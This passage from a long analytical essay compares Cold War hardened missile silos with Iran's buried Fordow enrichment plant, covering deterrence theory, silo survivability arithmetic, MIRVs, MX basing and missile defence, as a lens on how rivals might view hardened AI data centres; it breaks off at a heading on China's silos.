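# Why hardened missile silos steadied deterrence, why buried enrichment plants alarmed rivals, and which of the two hardened AI compute resembles

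## Two kinds of buried facility and the terms needed to compare them

Hardening means building or burying a facility so that it survives an attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in concrete silos, and many American strategists came to think that this made nuclear war less likely. Iran later put uranium centrifuges under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and its rivals saw this as a way to protect a rapid effort to build a bomb. The United States bombed the site in June 2025. These different reactions bear on how states will respond if others start hardening the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence.

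The best-known American silos held the Minuteman, a missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union in about half an hour. By 1965, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile National Historic Site*, the Air Force had 1,000 Minutemen in six fields, mostly on the Great Plains. Each missile had its own unmanned silo under a 90-ton door. The Air Force kept the silos at least three and a half miles apart so that one explosion could not destroy two of them, and it chose sites far inland, away from any Soviet missile submarines off the coasts. The Park Service describes the force's purpose as striking back after a Soviet attack, but says only that it was "not necessarily meant for first-strike capability".

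Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies about 300 feet underground. *The Fallout Factor in Targeting Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as Iran's most fortified nuclear target. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s, the heaviest "bunker-buster" bombs in the US arsenal, on the plant. President Trump claimed it was totally obliterated, but early satellite images suggested only partial damage, and other American officials would not confirm that the bombs had destroyed it.

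### What hardening does, and against which weapons

A silo can stay standing and still fail if the shock wrecks its missile. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) therefore treats a silo as hard to the extent that its missile can still launch after a nuclear attack. A nuclear explosion produces radiation, heat, an electromagnetic pulse, a blast wave in the air and a shock through the ground. Designers pick a level of blast that the silo should withstand and protect it against the other effects to the same level.

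Analysts usually reduce all this to one number, the peak overpressure, which is the extra air pressure that the blast wave brings, in pounds per square inch (psi). For a bomb of Y megatons exploding on the surface at a distance of r thousand feet, the standard approximation is

peak overpressure = 3,300 × (Y / r³) + 192 × √(Y / r³)

Pressure falls off steeply with distance. One megaton gives about 3,500 psi at 1,000 feet and only about 480 psi at 2,000 feet. Take a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi, towards the low end of the few thousand that Snyder gives for modern silos. A one-megaton warhead has to land within roughly 370 metres to destroy it. Whether it does so depends on the missile's accuracy, which engineers express as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. The chance that a single warhead destroys the silo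 is then

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

With a CEP of 740 metres, the attacker has about a 16 per cent chance of destroying this silo. Halving the CEP to 370 metres raises the chance to 50 per cent, and halving it again raises it to about 94 per cent. The formula is only a proxy, because soil varies and a larger bomb holds the same pressure for longer and so does more harm. But it shows that hardening raises the number and quality of warheads an attacker needs without making the silo invulnerable, and that better guidance can cancel the protection.

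Conventional weapons now endanger silos too. Snyder modelled two American cruise missiles whose conventional warheads penetrate the ground before exploding, and calculated that a single missile would typically have a well over 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo. The calculation relies on published accuracies and old test data, and no one has tested it on a live silo. Still, it suggests that protection designed against a nuclear near miss may fail against a precise conventional hit.

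A missile has to leave its silo within minutes, so the silo must sit at the surface under a lid. A factory or command post doesn't have to, so its builders can protect it with depth. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) put many underground command complexes and missile tunnels at 100 to 400 metres down. In one set of calculations, the same penetrating weapon reached 100 metres in silty clay but only 12 metres in medium-strength rock. The committee concluded that conventional penetrators could not reach many of the more important buried targets, and that even a 300-kiloton nuclear penetrator would not have a high probability of success against targets deeper than about 200 metres. The report was written before the GBU-57 entered service. Fordow is about 90 metres (300 feet) deep, which would put it within reach of a nuclear weapon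 and, at best, at the edge of what conventional bombs can do.

In computer security, "hardening" means closing off the routes hackers use to get in. "Cyber hardening" is a clearer name for this, since it involves no physical reinforcement.

### Striking first, striking back and striking early

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation by whatever survives. The terms describe how a state uses its weapons, and the same missile may be capable of either. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, made the distinction central to the theory of deterrence. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." On that view, even a large arsenal deters very little if an enemy can destroy it on the ground.

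In another RAND paper of the same year, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) considered what happens when both sides have such arsenals. He asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a war that neither wanted. Pollack (2017), in a talk to the American Physical Society, retells the paper's opening example. A homeowner and a burglar surprise each other, both with guns drawn. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each has some reason to fear that the other will shoot, which is a reason to shoot first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. A temptation too small to cause an attack by itself can grow as each side allows for the other's fear.

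Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a tense crisis. Protected forces help because a state whose missiles will survive an attack has less need to fire them in a hurry, and its enemy has less to gain from trying to destroy them. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) therefore wanted retaliatory forces that were more secure and "less in need of striking quickly to avoid its own destruction". Pollack counts concrete silos, along with mobile and hidden weapons, among the steps the superpowers took against the pressure to attack first.

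The silo case has limits as evidence. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) points out that silo hardness and missile accuracy are only some of the factors that would enter a decision to attack first. Bad advice, misperception, emotion and poor communication matter too, but Cold War analysts tended to neglect them because they were harder to model. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) argues that Schelling adapted the idea of stability from models of the national economy, and that Wohlstetter and others then used it to support basing plans they had already worked out. If so, the broad agreement among strategists about stability is weaker evidence for the idea than it looks, though the idea may still be right.

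Strategists distinguish preemptive attacks from preventive ones. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a preemptive attacker believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first rather than second. The report's standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attacker faces no imminent attack but wants to fight sooner rather than later, before a rival becomes stronger. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was preventive.

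Under international law, a truly preemptive attack generally counts as self-defence and a preventive one usually does not, which may be partly why governments like to say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive", as the 2002 US National Security Strategy did. Preemptive attacks are rare, and even a state that sees a military advantage in one may hold back, as Israel did in October 1973 when it decided against preempting Egypt because of the political consequences.

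Crisis stability concerns only the first of these motives. Acton defines a crisis as stable if neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. A crisis could be stable in this sense even if one state had a strong motive to bomb a factory that would make the other more dangerous in five years.

### Enrichment and breakout

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs split to release energy. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning gaseous uranium in long chains of centrifuges.

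Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, and enriching to reactor level takes most of the work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and the rest are the heavier uranium-238. If we assume for simplicity that the plant loses none of the 7, it must remove about 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, the level of the Iranian stockpile that CSIS describes, only about four more heavier atoms must be removed to reach 90 per cent. An outside observer who sees a working enrichment plant therefore sees most of what a state needs to make bomb fuel, whatever the plant is currently producing.

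Breakout is a dash from a permitted or ambiguous capability to a weapon, or to some other decisive advantage, before others can stop it. How long this takes a state with an enrichment plant depends on how many centrifuges it has and how enriched its uranium already is, and the state must still turn the material into a working bomb. Its rivals also need time to notice the dash, agree on what they have seen and act.

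### Compute, training and inference

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips used to train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, whether it is answering a user's question or working through a long task on its own. Many chips can do both training and inference.

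A data centre's purpose can be as hard to determine as an enrichment plant's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that some facilities run AI and ordinary cloud services side by side. The building that trains a model may therefore also handle email and payments. Data centres are also much bigger than silos. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the developers of Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Gulf, first planned it at ten square miles. Most data centres sit above ground, and none can move when a threat appears.

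### The usual explanation, and the question about AI

The usual explanation is that silos were reassuring because they protected the ability to retaliate, while the buried enrichment plant at Fordow was alarming because it protected production. If an enrichment plant survives an attack, its owner can go on to make something it does not yet have, and the rival that failed to destroy the plant will then face a stronger opponent.

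That account is plausible, but the two cases differ in too many ways for the contrast alone to confirm it. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it dug its silos, and the Soviet Union could not have attacked the silos without risking a nuclear war. Iran had no bomb, had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one, and faced enemies that could bomb Fordow at far lower risk. Any of these differences, or several together, might explain the two reactions. The phrase "protects retaliation" is also incomplete, because a missile that can survive an attack can also be fired first, and how it is used depends partly on its owner.

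Rivals could see a hardened AI data centre as a safeguard against attack, like a missile silo, or as cover for a bid for dominance, like Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow. This became a practical question in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March and Ukrainian drones hit data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October. By the autumn, the plan for Stargate UAE, which Iran had threatened by name, was reportedly under review.

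## How a hardened silo protects retaliation

Wohlstetter disagreed with the many Western politicians and commentators who by 1958 believed that nuclear deterrence was more or less automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach Russia, but the Russians would aim at the bombers first. He estimated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the huge attack directed at it would be about one in a million.

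What matters for deterrence, on this argument, is how much damage a country could still do after the other side has attacked. Wohlstetter listed six obstacles that a retaliatory force has to get over:

- It must operate year after year in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
- It must survive the enemy's attack.
- Someone must still be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
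- Its bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
- They must get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
- They must destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

A hardened silo mainly helps a missile survive an attack. Wohlstetter expected the Minuteman, then still in development, to survive well because the Air Force could shelter it, disperse it and keep it ready to fire. But a missile small enough to disperse easily has less room for decoys and carries a smaller warhead. In one of his examples, killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if they had no shelters, but about 60 if they had shelters that could withstand 100 psi.

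Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) wrote in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* that hardened missiles, "even in large numbers", would not guarantee deterrence by themselves, because commanders and communications had to survive too. They wanted the Air Force to replace its exposed control centres with a mixture of very hard and mobile ones. They also doubted that the threat of a small retaliation would always be enough to deter an attack. In a bad enough crisis, Soviet leaders might decide to attack if they expected ten million dead from American retaliation but 150 million dead if the United States struck first.

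### One hundred missiles in the open and in silos

The formula for one warhead's chance of destroying one silo, 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²), also shows how much hardening can protect a whole force. Suppose an enemy aims one warhead, with a CEP of 1 km, at each of a country's 100 missiles. If the missiles stand in the open, the lethal radius might be 3 km. Each missile then has a 1 in 512 chance of surviving, and the owner should expect to lose them all. If silos cut the lethal radius to 0.5 km, each missile has an 84 per cent chance, and about 84 survive. The effect is so large because the formula squares the ratio, so a lethal radius one-sixth as long makes the exponent 36 times smaller.

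| Lethal radius | Pressure at that distance from a one-megaton surface burst | Missiles left after the attack | Missiles available if the owner fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | about 10 psi | 0 | 100 |
| 1 km | about 125 psi | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 km | about 840 psi | 84 | 100 |

These idealised figures assume that every attacking missile works and that each warhead misses independently of the others. An attacker with unreliable missiles would do worse.

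The last column matters most to the argument for silos. If the owner fires first, its missiles leave before any enemy warhead arrives, so they don't need the silos' protection, and hardening doesn't improve their range or accuracy. Hardening therefore raises the number of missiles available for retaliation from roughly none to 84 but leaves the number available for a first strike at 100. An attacker could still benefit by firing half its missiles and keeping the other half safe in their silos to threaten a second strike. But hardening helps that attacker much less than it helps a country that has to absorb the first strike.

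An exposed missile is better suited to striking first than to retaliating. In the late 1950s the United States was preparing to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter doubted that they could survive an attack, but warned that missiles like these would still be well suited to a surprise attack. The Soviet Union might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose. He thought such a force would tend "to provoke rather than to deter general war" unless the United States could also retaliate.

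Hardening can also force an attacker to use up more missiles than it destroys. In the example, an enemy with one warhead per missile would use 100 missiles to destroy 16, and so would disarm itself faster than it disarms its victim. To leave fewer than ten survivors, it would have to aim 14 warheads at each silo, or 1,400 in all. More accurate missiles, and missiles with several warheads each, later made this ratio much less discouraging to an attacker.

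Silos also make it easier to disperse a force. Two missiles count as separate targets if they are far enough apart that one bomb can't destroy both, which takes much less land when the bomb's lethal radius is 0.5 km than when it is 3 km. A force crowded together can cost far less to destroy than to maintain. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers on one base, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. A Soviet missile costing about 16 million dollars might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would have a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

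### Why a protected force can wait

The other half of the case for silos rests on the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling analysed in 1958. Vulnerable weapons make that fear more dangerous, as some invented figures show. Suppose a government expects 20 million of its people to die if it strikes first, because a few enemy weapons will survive, and 100 million to die if the enemy strikes first. If neither side strikes, nobody dies. A government that cares only about minimising its own expected deaths should attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20 per cent. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, so alarm on one side gives the other a reason to be alarmed. Now suppose both sides protect their missiles, so that even a successful surprise attack brings retaliation that kills 90 million. The threshold rises to 90 per cent, which makes a false alarm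 or a rumour in a crisis much less likely to start a war.

This is why Schelling, in his 1960 essay on arms stabilisation, thought the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first. That advantage made war more likely even if both sides had it. He suggested that giving up some American capability for surprise attack might be a good bargain if it denied the Soviets the same capability.

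A force that wasn't protected had to react very quickly, which was also dangerous. The US Air Force tried to save its bombers from surprise attack by getting them off the ground within minutes of an alarm. Wilson recounts that in April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how a false alarm might send the American bombers north and the Soviets might happen to launch their own. The two fleets would then meet over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other side had started a war.

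A hardened silo lets a commander hold his missiles back while he checks whether a warning of attack is real, which matters because missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960), Wohlstetter quoted testimony to Congress from General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and long-range missiles. Power imagined a telephone call at 2:30 in the morning telling him that radars had picked up 1,000 objects and the computer had identified them as ballistic missiles, which left him about twelve minutes. He would launch the alert bombers without hesitation, since a mistake would do no harm. He would not launch the missiles, because the radar operator might call back two or three minutes later to say that the blips had disappeared. Power said this was why the missile sites "have to be hardened."

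Because missiles in a hardened silo can survive an attack, their owner has more time to decide whether to retaliate. The government doesn't have to launch on a radar reading alone, and can wait until warheads have actually exploded. Its enemy benefits too, since a false alarm is less likely to provoke a strike.

### From exposed missiles to silos

The American nuclear force of the late 1950s was much more vulnerable. Stewart Alsop described how this changed in a *Saturday Evening Post* article of 1 December 1962, which the CIA (1962) circulated internally. In 1957 almost all of America's nuclear striking power sat on about 42 above-ground bomber bases, and one hydrogen bomb per base might have destroyed nearly all of it. That year the government's Gaither Committee warned that the Soviets might soon be able to do this. The Air Force put part of its bomber force on 15-minute alert, and the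 government sped up work on missiles and a chain of warning radars. By late 1962 half of the 1,500 bombers were on alert.

This worked only if the warning came. The radars covered the northern approaches, so missiles fired from Cuba would have bypassed them. In Alsop's account, McNamara saw the Soviet missile sites in Cuba as a trap because, without warning, the bombers would have been as exposed as they had been in 1957.

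The early missiles were no safer. America's first intercontinental missiles, about 60 large liquid-fuelled Atlases and early Titans, stood above ground. A warhead exploding several miles away could destroy them, and crews needed a long time to prepare them for firing. The first hard Titan and Minuteman sites came into service only in the autumn of 1962. An attacker needed a direct hit or a very close miss to disable one of these missiles. The Minuteman also used solid fuel, so its crew could fire it almost at once. Alsop reported that the Air Force would have hard missiles in the low hundreds by the end of 1963 and more than 800 a year later.

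The Pentagon's rule of thumb was that the Soviets would need eight missiles to destroy one hardened American missile. The kill formula gives roughly the same number if each attacking missile has a one in four chance of destroying its target and the attacker wants to be 90 per cent sure of success. American intelligence believed that the Soviets had only about 100 intercontinental missiles at the time, enough by the Pentagon's rule to destroy about a dozen silos.

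Survivability also influenced which missiles the United States wanted. According to Time's *Defense*, McNamara criticised relying on enormous bombs because the huge missiles needed to carry them were harder and more expensive to protect. He said that most of the land-based missile force was already hardened and dispersed, and that a substantial part of it could still fire after "any conceivable Soviet first strike".

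In *Nuclear Heuristics*, a sympathetic collection of the Wohlstetters' writings, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter and their close colleagues with introducing the hardened missile silo and the working distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces. Wohlstetter is therefore an important source on the reasoning behind silos, but hardly a neutral judge of how well it worked.

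### What Americans said when the Soviets hardened their missiles

American officials' reaction to Soviet silos is a better test of whether they thought hardening was stabilising than their approval of American ones, because Soviet silos made Soviet missiles harder for the United States to destroy. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that a country may have been able to destroy exposed missiles for years and then lose that ability when the other side puts them in silos. In his example, an American missile with moderate accuracy and yield may seriously threaten a Soviet silo that can withstand 300 psi, but probably not one that can withstand 2,000. For a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1 km, the formulas give a chance of success of about 30 per cent against the weaker silo and 9 per cent against the stronger one.

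In 1962 Alsop suggested to McNamara that the Soviets would surely have protected missiles of their own eventually, and he summed up McNamara's answer as "the sooner, the better". Shapley (1993), in *Promise and Power*, describes the sensation this caused. The American right was aghast that a defence secretary could want the enemy's missiles to survive, after the Air Force had spent billions of dollars and more than a decade on the means to destroy them. By then McNamara had reason to expect Soviet silos anyway, because an intelligence review that reached President Kennedy in July 1962 had confirmed that the Soviets would harden some of their missile sites.

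"The sooner, the better" was Alsop's paraphrase, and McNamara's reasoning in the interview was narrower than the phrase suggests. He said that if the Soviets attacked while their remaining missiles were still vulnerable, they could not expect to strike again, so they would probably hit cities and military targets at the same time. If both sides had missiles that could survive an attack, a war might stay confined to military targets, and "then you might have a more stable 'balance of terror'". Much of this reasoning is about restraint after a war has started. His clearest statement on whether silos make war less likely concerned his own side. Because American forces could survive an attack, he said, there was "no pressure on us whatsoever to preempt".

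Alsop found that many senior officers, including General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with McNamara in substance. Others disagreed, and scepticism about answering a nuclear attack by striking only military targets was particularly strong in the Air Force, where some officers doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war so finely.

Survival later became the official test of deterrence. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara defined deterrence as the ability to absorb the full weight of a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, planners required the United States to be able to ride out a surprise attack and then destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the population. Meeting that standard took a much smaller arsenal than a plan to destroy Soviet missiles,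 because cities are far easier to destroy than hardened silos.

Arms controllers concluded that fewer weapons are not always safer if the aim is to prevent surprise attack. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considered a treaty limit on missiles and asked how many would be left to retaliate after an enemy's first strike. In the 100-missile example, 84 missiles survive when one side fires one at each enemy silo. If each side has only 20, about 17 survive the same kind of attack. A country that thinks it needs 50 missiles for a convincing retaliation is therefore safe only under the higher limit.

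But Schelling doubted that secure missiles would automatically reassure a rival. In the 1960 essay he imagined a crash programme to build a more secure land-based force, funded by a sharp rise in the defence budget. He thought this could steady the situation or upset it, depending on "whether the enemy can perceive that we are making the world safer for him". He also conceded that few weapons are indisputably useful only for striking first or only for striking back. He advised building a force that was conspicuously good at waiting out a crisis and bad at starting a war. Even then, he wasn't sure that the Soviets would interpret it correctly.

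### Whether protection emboldens the owner

If a country no longer fears losing its missiles, it may push its rivals harder. This seems to be the most serious objection to the case for silos. McNamara gave it some support when he told Alsop that the discovery of American superiority in missiles had "made it possible to take a firm line with our adversaries". He was talking about the whole balance of forces rather than silos, but greater confidence that missiles would survive an attack could plausibly have the same effect.

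American targeting policy sharpened the worry. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States would aim, as far as feasible, at Soviet forces rather than Soviet cities. Shapley reports that the Kremlin and other critics asked why Washington would wait for a Soviet attack if American missiles could disarm the Soviet Union after one. Leitenberg found strong evidence in declassified archives that American commanders did fully intend to strike Soviet nuclear forces preemptively. He adds that Soviet doctrine also called for preemption until at least 1968–69. It is still unclear whether American civilian leaders would have given the order.

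A protected force makes its owner safe from being disarmed, but not from retaliation. The United States was far ahead when McNamara's advisers told Alsop that even if an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet missiles and bombers, the rest could still destroy the major cities of Europe and America. Soviet silos would make such an attack even less attractive, which is a good reason for an American to welcome them. Vulnerability also doesn't reliably make a country cautious, because a country with exposed missiles has to worry about losing them if it waits.

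Protecting the ability to retaliate addresses the fear of a deliberate nuclear attack fairly well, provided that both sides have forces that can survive one. It does much less about smaller confrontations. A government confident that its opponent won't start a nuclear war may take more risks in smaller conflicts, and its opponent may do the same. McNamara told Alsop that nobody would have believed a nuclear threat in response to the Berlin Wall. He had already put about $8 billion more into non-nuclear forces than the previous administration had planned, to give the United States another way to respond.

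## When protecting weapons did not reassure

The calculation in which 84 of 100 missiles survive an attack assumes warheads with a CEP of 1 km. If the CEP falls to 0.25 km and nothing else changes, including the strength of the silos, each warhead has a 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo it targets, and only about six missiles survive.

Hardening the silos further is a difficult way to fix this. To get back to 84 survivors, the owner would have to cut the lethal radius from 500 metres to 125, which requires silos that can withstand nearly 50,000 psi instead of about 840. Halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as multiplying the bomb's yield by eight.

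### Several warheads on one missile

Suppose each side starts with 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 0.5 km. Accuracy alone would still leave the attacker worse off, since it would use 100 missiles to destroy 94. The MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) changed this by letting one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

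| Attacker's CEP | Warheads on each missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84 |
| 0.25 km | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 km | 10 | 1 | 90 | 6 |
| 0.25 km | 10 | 2 | 80 | fewer than 1 |

The table somewhat overstates the effectiveness of the ten-warhead missile, because its warheads would be smaller than one megaton. With half-megaton warheads, one per silo would leave about 17 survivors and two would leave about three. The attacker would still have a large advantage.

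If both sides have ten-warhead missiles, whoever fires first can use 200 warheads to destroy nearly 1,000. Each silo is a tempting target, and the missile inside is an excellent weapon for attacking the other side's silos, so its owner has a reason to fire it before losing it. If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker can destroy at most one warhead for each one it uses.

By 1983 this was a central American worry. President Reagan had set up the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), under Brent Scowcroft, to decide the future of America's land-based missiles. The commission reported that the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 intercontinental missile launchers with over 5,000 warheads, while the United States had 1,047 with about 2,150. It judged that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the American silos with only part of their force. That is plausible, since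 aiming two warheads at each silo would take about 2,100 of the more than 5,000 they had.

The commission worried most about the SS-18 and SS-19, large, accurate missiles in silos that most American missiles couldn't destroy. The Soviets had deployed more than 600 of them. The commission thought it dangerous that the Soviets could destroy hardened targets while the United States could not, and it wanted American missiles that could threaten Soviet silos in return. In 1962, McNamara had welcomed the prospect of Soviet silos. Early Soviet missiles, unlike the SS-18, couldn't take away an opponent's ability to retaliate. The United States also had a large lead then, which made a rival's silos easier to welcome.

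Analysts disagreed about how great the danger was. According to Leitenberg, Paul Nitze thought that a United States that had lost its silos would not dare to strike back, because the Soviets would still have most of their warheads to use against American cities. Nitze thought this expectation alone would let Moscow extract concessions in a crisis. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others replied that such an attack would not succeed, and that no Soviet leader could assume an American president would do nothing. Leitenberg himself thought most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated, partly because nobody knew how well missiles would perform in a massive simultaneous launch.

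The commission's own figures mostly support Garwin and Bundy. American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads, and those at sea would survive an attack on the silos. The Soviets would also have found it hard to destroy both the silos and the bombers. If they timed all their warheads to land at once, the bombers would take off on warning of the first launches. If they fired their submarine and land-based missiles at the same moment, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos, and the president could launch the missiles in that time.

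An attack on the silos alone was a harder case. Silos were supposed to remove the pressure to act on a warning, but with no earlier explosions to confirm it, the president would have to trust the warning or risk losing most of the missiles.

### Hiding the MX and letting the Soviets count it

The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for something better than Minuteman silos to the mid-1960s, when engineers could already see that fixed targets would eventually become vulnerable. The search later centred on the MX, a missile weighing nearly 100 tons that could carry ten warheads. According to Sevin (2019), in *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, the Pentagon had a list of 30 basing ideas by 1980, including putting missiles on airships, on inland ships and in orbit. Another was a covered trench several miles long, where the missile could move unseen. Engineers feared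 that a nuclear fireball breaking into the trench would send a shock along its whole length, so the government tested this by exploding a nuclear device underground next to five concrete tubes. The pressure faded faster than the engineers had predicted, but the Pentagon didn't pursue the trench.

President Carter chose a plan in which the Air Force would move 200 MX missiles at random among 4,600 shelters, spaced about a mile apart in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who didn't know which shelters were full would have to hit all of them, which would use up most of the Soviet land-based warheads. Each attacking warhead would destroy, on average, less than half an American warhead (2,000 MX warheads divided by 4,600 shelters), whereas one that hit a silo with a missile in it might destroy ten.

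The plan depended on hiding the missiles' locations from the Soviets, but arms control required that the Soviets be able to count them. Otherwise, they might suspect that the United States had filled far more than 200 shelters. American planners assumed that Moscow would never accept inspectors on the ground, so the Soviets would have to count by satellite. The designers put viewing ports in the roof of each shelter so that the Soviets could see whether it was empty. The Air Force would presumably have had to shuffle the missiles again afterwards. The ports made the shelters more expensive and perhaps weaker, and in 1981 the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, recommended that the Pentagon restudy whether it needed them.

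Satellites could count launchers much more easily than warheads, so treaties limited launchers. As the President's Commission pointed out, this encouraged both sides to put as many warheads as they could on each missile, which helped make silos more tempting to attack.

The shelters also depended on a limit on Soviet warheads. Without one, the Soviets could build more warheads as the Americans built more shelters, and the commission wasn't sure that shelters would be cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) found five feasible ways to base the missile, all with serious risks, high costs or other significant drawbacks. The perimeters of the shelter complexes would have enclosed about 8,000 square miles, and local opposition was strong. Some conservatives, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, disliked a design that arms control had dictated.

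Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981 and then proposed packing the missiles close together in extremely hard silos, so that the first warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. Sevin reports that researchers thought they could make silos 50 to 100 times harder than Minuteman's, which is about the increase required in the 100-missile example when the CEP falls to 0.25 km. Critics answered that Soviet accuracy would catch up anyway, and their view prevailed.

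The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos while engineers designed a small missile with a single warhead. This was a strange conclusion to a search for survivability, because it put very valuable missiles into silos that the commission itself believed the Soviets could destroy. Steven Miller, writing for the Belfer Center (1983), called the findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". The commission argued that the bombers and submarines made the weakness of the silos tolerable, and that 100 missiles were too few to threaten the whole Soviet force. They would have carried about 1,000 warheads, fewer than one for each Soviet launcher. The United States deployed 50 of the missiles, starting in 1986, and had retired them all by September 2005.

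### Why shielding cities was worse than shielding silos

A country can also protect its missiles by shooting down the warheads aimed at them. President Johnson decided in 1967 to build a light missile defence, and in 1969 President Nixon redirected it to protect American missiles and bombers rather than cities. Nixon told reporters in *Press Conference No. 4* that the system "safeguards our deterrent", and that building more offensive missiles instead would provoke the Soviets. In 1972 he signed a treaty that nearly abolished the system.

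The 100-missile example helps to explain why. Suppose a country puts 50 interceptors around its cities, and each can stop one warhead. If an enemy fires 100 warheads at those cities, 50 get through. But if the country strikes first with accurate missiles and leaves its enemy with only six warheads, the interceptors can stop all six. A mediocre defence of cities is therefore most useful to the side that starts the war. It would frighten a rival even if its owner had built it without planning to strike first.

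If the same interceptors guard the country's silos, about 53 missiles survive an enemy first strike of 100 accurate warheads, instead of six. If the country strikes first, short-range interceptors at remote silos do nothing to protect its cities from retaliation. Like concrete, they help the side that is attacked first. Defending silos is also easier than defending cities, because a silo defence only has to save enough missiles for retaliation, while a city defence has to stop almost every warhead.

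In practice the two were hard to tell apart. Nixon's plan had 12 sites and also offered the whole country some protection against a small attack, such as one from China. Senator Edmund Muskie warned in the Congressional Record in 1969 that Moscow would respond as if the system worked perfectly. He said Moscow could cancel out the extra protection by producing missiles for a few more months. Muskie accepted that the United States might one day need to defend its retaliatory forces.

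The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with this by banning any defence of a whole country and limiting each side to two sites, one around its capital and one at a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they couldn't easily guide a defence of the interior (Department of State, 1972). Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

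The treaty allowed limited defence of cities as well as silos. A 1974 protocol cut each side to one site, and the United States kept its silo defence in North Dakota while the Soviets kept their defence of Moscow. The Soviet site was tolerable because it was small. American submarines alone carried thousands of warheads, so 100 interceptors could not protect the Soviet Union from retaliation. The American site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

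Some experts rejected the reasoning behind the treaty. Ford (1969) cited the arms control specialist D. G. Brennan, who argued that spending on defence would reduce what the Soviets could gain by attacking, without adding to the American threat to them. This would be a good argument if both sides had only defences, but it is weaker when they also have missiles accurate enough to destroy some of the other side's weapons before they can be used in retaliation.

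The treaty also doesn't prove that both governments were content to remain vulnerable. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found from archives that neither superpower ever settled on accepting vulnerability and that both kept looking for a way to escape it. The President's Commission thought the Soviets had signed only because the United States was already building a defence. In December 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would leave the treaty to build a new defence system, and it left six months later.

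### China's new silos

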